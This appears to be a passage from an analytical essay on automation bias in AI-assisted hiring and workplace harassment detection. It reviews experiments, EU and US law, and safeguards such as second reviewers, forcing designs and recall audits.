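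The British Post Office is the best-documented case of an organisation trusting a system over people, although its Horizon software kept branch accounts and didn't classify text. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible for the money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters had little access to such evidence. In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found in 2019 that bugs could make Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Automation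 bias explains only part of this, because the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office knew of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and failed to investigate or disclose them properly.

### Screening résumés with a biased AI

The clearest experimental evidence on how an AI's errors carry over into employment decisions comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had experience in a different occupation and was included to check whether participants were paying attention.

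Each participant did the first round without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked the same kinds of résumés. They also reversed the bias for some participants, so the AI favoured candidates whom real models tended to rank lower.

Because participants chose three people, those who passed over the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other. These are the results for the better-paid jobs:

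| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People resisted only the completely biased AI, and only about one time in ten. For the low-paid jobs, they followed its recommendations about 85% of the time. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that the team ran an experiment with AI-written résumés because real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

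Participants who later described the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. When the AI always favoured non-White candidates for the better-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose more White candidates. This comparison was exploratory, and participants may have formed their opinion of the AI only when the researchers asked for it.

The experiment has an important limit as evidence of over-reliance, because participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose among four equally good candidates. It shows that people follow a biased AI's recommendations, which could be illegal discrimination, but not that they would reject a clearly better candidate because the AI did. Participants were also online workers, many with little experience of hiring. Wilson and colleagues excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants chose the unqualified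 candidate and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 of the original 2,300.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision, don't adequately address this problem. That seems right about a rule that requires only somebody's approval, but European data protection law already requires more.

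### When a person's approval doesn't count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer could therefore automatically reject every applicant whose cover letter scores above 0.9 on an AI-text detector only if the decision were necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

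According to a 2024 Resume Builder survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

Having a person approve each rejection doesn't necessarily exempt the employer from Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines give no minimum time per case or maximum rate of agreement. A recruiter who agrees with the detector 99% of the time might be approving its output without checking it, or might have an excellent detector, so an employer that wants to show meaningful oversight would do better to keep records of what the recruiter looked at.

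The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. Schufa calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a lender then refused the person credit. The court held that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could make the vendor of a detector used in hiring responsible for a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the vendor only supplied a percentage. The ruling was about credit scores, however, and it is not settled whether it extends to AI-text detectors.

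Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more decisions without human involvement if the employer tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health information. A decision still counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

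European employers also have to justify the monitoring itself. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. Among other failings, the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring went.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk (*Article 14*). Providers, usually the vendors, must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

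These duties don't yet apply to employers' systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They published the first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

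Older detectors may remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111 of the Act, a private employer's high-risk system that was already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Regularly replacing the language model behind a detector might well count as a significant change, but the Act doesn't specify how much change is enough.

#### Which detectors count as high-risk

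The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that analyses and filters job applications and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, these systems are high-risk because they can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights.

In *Employment*, the European Commission gives examples of high-risk systems. One scores applicants' written answers and ranks the applicants for interview. Another produces risk scores from background checks, and it remains high-risk even though a caseworker formally reviews each file, because in practice the score heavily influences who advances. The examples don't include a harassment detector or a detector of AI-written text, but these two systems are similar.

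If recruiters use an AI-text detector to filter applicants, it looks more like the answer-scoring system than the licence-checking system a vendor might prefer as a comparison. The licence-checking system checks professional licences against official registers and flags problems for staff to follow up. The Commission exempts it because it performs a narrow procedural task. It relies on a record of whether somebody holds a licence, while a detector only estimates who wrote a letter.

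A harassment detector seems to fall under the monitoring of workers' behaviour. The Commission exempts software that compiles attendance records, partly because it doesn't monitor, score or flag employees. A harassment detector flags what employees write, and some products build up a picture of a person over months. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that a system on the list can't use the exemptions if it performs profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone. A phishing filter that only screens incoming mail probably isn't high-risk under the employment rules, since it doesn't evaluate staff or applicants.

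Law firms start from different presumptions about whether workplace AI tools are high-risk. Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* says the tools it discusses are "generally" not high-risk, though it adds that the answer isn't always clear-cut. Faegre Drinker reads the Commission's approach as a test of whether the AI meaningfully shapes access to jobs, even if a person makes the final decision. Courts will ultimately decide, but they can't apply the employment rules until those rules take effect.

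Since February 2025, a separate provision of the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines indicate that the ban doesn't cover software that analyses the tone of written messages, but a product that detects anger from workers' voices in recorded calls could be illegal.

#### What employers will have to do

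Once the rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell individuals when such a system helps make decisions about them. According to the European Commission's *Recital 92*, existing duties to inform or consult workers still apply.

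Employers will also have to monitor how the system performs, suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a harassment case. If the junior colleague complains eight months after the dinner message, the employer may already have deleted the log of how the detector scored it, unless another law or the employer's own policy required keeping it longer.

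The Act's strictest human-review rule covers remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require a second person to verify a harassment flag, even if someone could lose their job because of it.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility. Providers must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A vendor could display a warning on every alert while the employer gives each reviewer 300 alerts a day. That employer might be breaching its own duty to give overseers "necessary support", but nobody knows yet how much support the law will require. Proving whether a reviewer was "aware" of something is also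 hard. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and followed many of them anyway, so awareness may be the wrong thing for the law to require.

An amendment has weakened the Act's broader training duty. Providers and employers originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop this knowledge. The European Union justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller firms.

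### American rules on automated decisions and monitoring

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, so an employer's duties depend largely on where it operates. *BiasLab* (2026) explains that New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless they have published an independent bias audit. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that treats an AI-text score as one factor among many may not need an audit.

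The audit also measures something other than accuracy. For each group defined by sex, race or ethnicity, it compares how often the tool selects candidates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If an AI-text detector passes 90% of one group's letters and 72% of another's, the second group's ratio is 0.8. The ratio measures the difference between the groups, not whether the flagged applicants used AI. A detector that wrongly flagged a fifth of every group would still have a perfect ratio of 1. The law requires the ratio to be published but sets no minimum.

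Illinois law covers more kinds of decision. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. The rule could apply to an employer that disciplines staff based on harassment flags. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's anti-discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum.

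Other state laws deal with notice. New York requires private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to give new employees written notice, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules. Maine now requires employers to notify workers about surveillance tools, according to HCAMag, and in July 2026 California was considering a bill that would require notice before employers deploy workplace AI. Illinois restricts the use of voiceprints and facial geometry, which could affect tools that analyse recorded meetings.

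These monitoring laws require employers to tell employees that software may read their messages, but they generally don't require employers to disclose how often the software is wrong. They also don't require employers to explain the monitoring in person, though Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, told HCAMag that a memo isn't enough and that senior leaders should do so.

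### What an American employer "knew or should have known"

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against harassment at work based on sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. When one co-worker harasses another, the employer is liable only if it was negligent, meaning that it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to take prompt and appropriate action. "Should have known" covers harassment that a reasonably careful employer would have discovered. The Supreme Court confirmed the negligence standard in *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013).

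The law is much less settled on how a detector changes the test. Leora Eisenstadt of the Fox School predicts that monitoring could increase an employer's liability, because an organisation that claims to monitor messages for harassment can't later deny knowing about it.

A harassed employee's argument is strongest where the detector flagged a real case. If a reviewer opened the alert, read an obvious sexual threat and closed it, the employer would have trouble claiming it didn't know. If nobody opened the alert, a court would probably ask whether a reasonable employer would have opened it. The employee could say that the company bought the system for this purpose and then ignored it. The employer could answer that more than 90% of its alerts were false and that it had a sensible order for reviewing them.

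Her prediction goes too far if it means that an employer knows what is in everything its software scans, because software can process a message without anyone learning its contents. If the detector missed the harassment, the better question is whether the employer was careless in relying on it. An employer that had tested the detector, kept other ways to complain open and read the relevant messages after a complaint would have a reasonable defence. An employer that raised the threshold for flagging messages to save money, knew that misses would increase and then dismissed complaints for lack of a flag would have a much weaker one. These are also predictions, and the result would depend on the facts and the court.

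This test might not apply to the dinner message, because a manager sent it. The law treats a harasser as a supervisor if the employer has given them power to take significant actions against the victim, such as firing, demoting or reassigning the victim to very different work. The parties could dispute whether control over one sales account is enough. If the manager is a supervisor and the harassment leads to such an action, the employer is liable whether or not it knew about the harassment.

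If no such action follows, the employer can defend itself by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. The Supreme Court established this defence in two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer would presumably cite its detector as evidence of reasonable care. But if an employee stayed silent because she assumed the software would report the manager, the employer could use her silence against her. An employer that advertises its monitoring to staff should therefore tell them that they still need to complain.

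Eisenstadt also worries about retaliation. Title VII protects employees who oppose harassment or take part in formal proceedings about it, so an employee whose case came to light through a flag may have done nothing that the law protects. However, in *Crawford v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the law protects an employee who describes harassment when answering questions in an employer's internal investigation, even if she didn't start the investigation. A victim whom HR interviews after a flag would therefore usually gain protection by describing what happened. She may still lack protection if the employer acts before speaking to her, for example by moving her to another office, which Eisenstadt notes can amount to retaliation.

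A wrongly flagged employee usually has less protection. Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for a mistaken reason as long as it isn't an illegal one. A union agreement or employment contract may require good cause, and an employee may have a discrimination claim if the detector flags members of a protected group more often than others. Otherwise, an American employer often takes a greater legal risk by ignoring a correct flag than by punishing someone over a false one.

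## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance

### A second reviewer, training and reminders

EU law will normally require two people to verify a facial recognition match, and an employer could adopt the same rule for harassment flags. A wrong flag would then get through only if both people made the same mistake, but in Skitka's research for NASA, two people working together made about as many errors as one.

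In that experiment, 48 students flew the simulated flights alone and 96 flew in pairs. The pilot in each pair used the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map and worked through multiplication problems. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

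| What the training told the crew | Wrong instructions followed, of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and people who use such aids tend to make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the training about the two kinds of error significantly reduced how many wrong instructions crews followed, and they still followed 43% of them. The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. None of the safeguards reduced how many events crews missed.

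These pairs shared one screen, and the co-pilot had no separate decision to make, so the experiment says little about two reviewers who judge a case independently. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how often both make the same mistake:

chance that both are wrong = *q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

If each reviewer has a 30% chance of upholding a false alarm and their errors are unrelated, both will uphold 9% of false alarms. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will uphold about 20%. Two reviewers who have both seen a score such as "threat, 85%" are likely to make related errors, so the second should read the conversation without seeing the score or the first reviewer's conclusion.

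A second review doubles the work and can miss real cases. If each reviewer independently recognises 70% of real cases, both will recognise only 49%. An employer could therefore reserve the second review for cases that are about to end in a warning or dismissal, where a false alarm does the most harm.

A superficial review may also make a bad process look fair. In two experiments described in an abstract (HKU Law, 2026), 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, and they considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a person. Having a person review the algorithm's recommendation removed this difference even when the review was minimal, though only partly among Black liberals. If employees react the same way, a lack of objections is poor evidence that an employer's reviewers are doing their job.

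Warnings about AI errors are cheaper than extra reviewers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested such warnings in three experiments set in medicine and found that they could reduce a biased AI's influence. In one experiment, 93% of the people who received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who received none. But a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance in a study by Puppart and Aru, according to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*. Together with Skitka's result, this suggests that employers should teach reviewers about the specific mistakes a detector makes, though the experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion.

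### Telling reviewers that they are checking an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether reviewers are more careful when they know that a judgement came from a machine. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, labelled as given by either a colleague or an AI. The fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could easily work out from a list marking each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect.

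When the fair grade was 8, teachers corrected the unfair grade less if they thought it came from an AI. Their own grades were on average 1.6 points from the fair one, compared with 1.4 when the label named a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label made the error 22% larger. When the original grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

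An unduly harsh grade resembles a false accusation at work, so this result is awkward for employers that rely on people to protect innocent staff. The effect is fairly small, though, and each teacher graded only one exercise. The explanation is also uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent, but teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions and gave those ratings only after grading.

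### Holding reviewers accountable

A reviewer who expects to justify a decision has more reason to look at the evidence. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-related errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The result did not fully carry over to professionals. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Professional pilots may also already feel accountable, which would leave less room for an experiment to increase that feeling.

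Accountability may matter most when the automation is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

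Employers should hold reviewers accountable for both missed cases and needless referrals. Scoring reviewers at the hypothetical bank on overall accuracy would reward them for closing every alert unread, so the bank should score them separately on the share of real cases they escalate and the share of false alarms they close. Someone who closes everything would then score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Blaming reviewers only for missed harassment would encourage them to refer almost everything.

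The bank could also record whether reviewers open the whole conversation. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that preselect job candidates, how intensively people checked the recommendations affected the quality of their decisions. But some reviewers may open conversations without reading them once they know the bank is recording this.

### Deciding before seeing the detector's output

Some safeguards work by changing when people see the system's output. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

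Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three designs meant to reduce over-reliance. People either made their own decision first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

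| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Results didn't differ significantly among the three designs, so the study provides no evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better than a half-minute delay.

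People resisted more wrong advice, but their total accuracy hardly changed. By subtraction, they seem to have been correct on about 67% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion immediately. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that difference, but forcing people to think may also make them reject some good advice. The trade-off is worthwhile when following a wrong flag does more harm than ignoring a correct one.

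People also found the forcing designs more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked these designs, though in the published ratings participants were not significantly less willing to use them than the ordinary AI. The designs most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A reviewer who doesn't enjoy it could satisfy a "decide first" rule by entering the same answer every time.

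Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

In a harassment review, the employer also has to hide which messages the detector flagged. If the queue contains only flagged messages, reviewers know that each one was flagged before they read it. The employer could mix in unflagged messages and hide all the scores until reviewers have answered. Adding one unflagged message for every flagged one would double the reading.

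A recruiter can easily read a letter before running it through a detector, which keeps the score from influencing their assessment of the applicant's skills. Reading first does less to help the recruiter judge whether AI wrote the letter, because untrained people recognise AI writing only slightly better than chance.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) conclude that it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI, unless people can correct the mistakes they make when using AI predictions. Phishing filters already work roughly this way. In the experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Contextual information did improve their performance, a finding that is more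 useful for harassment detection. Reviewers may likewise benefit more from seeing the previous month's messages than from a more precise score.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation of an AI's answer can show a reviewer where to look, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without the AI, according to *AI Watchdog*.

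Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check an AI's work. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong by replacing correct ones with plausible errors. One group could consult the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs most relevant to each answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

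| | Full article | Three relevant paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach a correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last row follows from the two above it, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

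share of wrong answers accepted = (share accepted − share judged correctly + 0.3) / 0.6

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who read the AI's explanations accepted far more of its errors. They still did well overall because they also accepted nearly all of its correct answers. An employer that measured only accuracy and speed would probably choose to provide the explanations, without noticing that its reviewers were missing more mistakes. The reviewers wouldn't notice either, since all three groups were about equally confident.

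The test somewhat disadvantaged explanations because Irons and colleagues had instructed a small language model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. An explanation that gave evidence on both sides might have done better. For answers that required people to combine information from several places, accuracy was highest with the full article, although not significantly higher than with the relevant paragraphs.

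A phishing filter could provide useful evidence by showing the real address behind a link, which an employee can compare with the address of the company's bank. For a harassment detector, the useful evidence would be the surrounding conversation. A paragraph explaining why a joke "demonstrates hostile intent" gives the reviewer another opinion to agree with. Highlighting words has a similar problem, since even random highlighting made people follow Lai and Tan's classifier more often.

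Evidence that a person can check is harder to get from detectors of AI-written text. TELL, the detector built by Creo and Ranganath, marks phrases and explains why each suggests a human or an AI. In one example, it points out that a text describes a system as having "two servers" and then calls one of them the client. A reader can confirm that contradiction, but people also contradict themselves, so it doesn't establish who wrote the text. Creo and Ranganath report that TELL's explanations won 72% of comparisons on qualities such as concreteness and whether a reader could prove them wrong. These ratings don't measure whether recruiters who read the explanations make fewer false accusations.

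### Using a second AI as the reviewer

An employer might use a language model to check another detector's output because a model doesn't get bored, but models can also defer to tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave pieces of code, some with security flaws, and notes from a code scanner to eleven model configurations from four vendors. Some notes falsely indicated that the code contained a safety check, and others that a check was missing.

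False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers but the false assurance in only 28%. When Liu and Gao prompted it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance but often hadn't checked.

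Prompt instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as claims to verify raised its accuracy from 64% to 82% on the vulnerable code that Liu and Gao used to choose the instruction. On new code, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. An employer that tries several prompts and keeps the best one can overestimate its benefit unless it tests that prompt on new cases.

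A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model checked each note against the code, and a second call, which was told which notes the first had refuted, judged the code. In a test on new code, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain wasn't statistically significant. The extra step doubles the number of calls.

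The code in this study contained everything a model needed to refute a false note. Office messages often lack such evidence, because a refusal made in person doesn't appear in them. Still, an employer that uses a second AI should let it read the conversation without the first detector's verdict, so that the lack of a flag can't influence it.

The second AI also needs to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose the bank runs another model, with the same 80% recall and 0.1% false positive rate, on all its unflagged messages. If the two models' errors are independent, the second will find 88 of the 110 missed cases and raise about 5,500 more false alarms. But it could find almost none of them if both models miss the same indirect remarks.

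### Measuring what the detector misses

An employer can't judge any of these safeguards properly without knowing what the detector misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged messages won't reliably show this when misconduct is rare. The bank has about 5.5 million unflagged messages a day, of which 110 are real cases. A sample of 3,000 would contain 0.06 real cases on average, so it has a 94% chance of containing none.

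Finding none would be much less reassuring than it sounds. If a share *p* of unflagged messages are real cases, the chance of finding none in *n* random messages is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with an empty sample:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / *n*

If the bank reads 3,000 unflagged messages and finds no real cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of unflagged messages that are real cases, or about 5,500 missed cases a day. The detector finds 440, so the audit would show only that the detector's recall is probably above 7%. To show with the same confidence that it finds at least half the real cases, the bank would have to read about 37,500 unflagged messages and find no real cases.

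A bank with more than a hundred reviewers could manage that, at perhaps ten seconds a message. But its auditors would have to recognise every real case, and people who search for rare targets miss many of them. The auditors would also need to see enough of each conversation to recognise indirect harassment. Random audits are much more practical where misses are common. If 1% of unflagged items were real cases, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged items would contain about 30.

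#### Auditing messages near the threshold

The bank could concentrate its checks on messages that were almost flagged. In the earlier comparison, lowering the threshold found 55 more real cases and produced about 49,500 more false alarms. A random sample of 3,000 messages from between the two thresholds would contain 3.3 real cases on average, about 55 times as many as a sample of the same size from all unflagged messages.

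If auditors found three, the bank could estimate that about 50 real cases were in the band. It would learn nothing about the other 55 missed cases, which score still lower. Messages that contain no abusive words, such as the dinner invitation, may be among them. To estimate all the misses, the bank would also have to sample the lower scores and add the results:

estimated misses = sum over score bands of (messages in band × share of sampled messages that are real cases)

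Auditing the lowest band would bring back the problem with random audits because the band is so large. Near-threshold audits are therefore better for deciding whether to move the threshold than for measuring recall.

#### Planting test cases

An employer that writes its own test messages knows which ones the detector should flag. If the employer plants 100 harassing messages and the detector flags 80, the detector probably catches between 71% and 87% of messages like these. The employer can also let the flagged messages go to reviewers and measure how many the whole process catches. The messages should come from test accounts so that no real employee is investigated.

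The result depends heavily on who writes the test messages. The systems in *SoftHateBench* caught far more of the open hate than of the subtlest versions, so a vendor could get almost any recall figure by choosing easier or harder tests. The people writing the messages also can't include kinds of harassment they haven't thought of. An employer could reduce this problem by adapting messages from past complaints, with names and details changed.

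Planted cases can also test whether reviewers resist the detector's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts rated teaching videos on their own and then saw an AI's scores, which included 26 planted errors. The study kept only errors that the experts could verify from the video. Employers should also use only errors that reviewers have the evidence to catch, because missing any other error doesn't necessarily show over-reliance.

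Most of the cases in such a test should be ones the detector gets wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI floor" for the score someone can get by copying the AI. If the detector is right on 90 of 100 test cases, a reviewer who copies it scores 90%, and one who catches two of its ten mistakes scores only 92%. Peh and colleagues also advise remeasuring the floor whenever the AI model changes, which for a vendor's product could be several times a year.

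#### Comparing flags with complaints

Complaints, exit interviews and reporting buttons can reveal misses that no tester imagined. For each case confirmed this way, the employer can look up whether the detector had already flagged the messages. Suppose employees report 20 cases that left evidence on monitored channels, and the detector had flagged five of them. This suggests a recall of 25%. If the detector had found 40 confirmed cases in total, the employer can also estimate how many exist:

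estimated real cases = cases found by detector × cases reported / cases found both ways

Here that is 40 × 20 / 5, or 160. The employer knows about only 55 of them.

The estimate is accurate only if the detector is equally good at finding reported and unreported cases. An explicit threat may be more likely than a subtle remark both to trigger a flag and to lead to a complaint, which would make recall look better than it is. The numbers are also small, and reports will fall if employees distrust HR or assume that the software has made complaining unnecessary. The reporting channel therefore has to work independently of the detector, and HR mustn't reject a complaint because the detector raised no flag, since such complaints could reveal what it misses.

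### Investigating complaints or searching everyone's messages

An employer can use a detector only after somebody complains, to find relevant messages, or run it continuously on everyone's messages. No experiment seems to have compared the two policies, but the base rates strongly favour using it only after a complaint.

Suppose the junior colleague complains and HR searches 2,000 messages between the two, of which 20 are harassing. At the bank's original setting, the detector would flag 16 of those and about two harmless messages, so its precision would be 89% instead of 7%. At the lower threshold, it would flag 18 harassing messages and about 20 harmless ones. An investigator could read all 38 in context and then, if the complaint were serious, the other 1,962.

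The investigator would also know from the complaint what happened in person. Someone who found the dinner invitation in a queue would think it harmless unless they knew about the two refusals. A missed message would also do less damage, because the investigation wouldn't depend on the detector raising a flag. The employer would search only the messages of a few people, and for a specific reason. Investigators could still become too suspicious of the accused, so they should look for messages that contradict the complaint as well as those that support it.

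However, this policy doesn't help someone who is afraid to complain. The sales manager controls the Leeds account, and the junior colleague may reasonably decide that complaining would do more harm than good. If the manager treats several juniors the same way, each may think they are the only one. A continuous search could connect their messages without any of them having to complain first. It could also find a credible threat of violence before anyone was hurt, whereas a complaint might come too late.

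An employer can make a continuous search less intrusive by limiting it to serious and fairly explicit conduct, such as threats and sexual demands. A high threshold would keep false alarms manageable, and reviewers could read the full conversation before anyone contacted the writer. The search would miss most indirect harassment, so the employer would still depend on complaints.

Scanning everyone's mail is much easier to justify for phishing, because attacks are common, security teams can usually check a flag, and a good filter finds more attacks than people do. For harassment, the complaint-led policy seems the better default until an employer has evidence that a wider search helps. A large employer could test this by introducing the search in randomly chosen offices first. It could then compare the number of confirmed cases that nobody had reported with the number of false accusations,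 and check whether employees in those offices had started to file fewer complaints.
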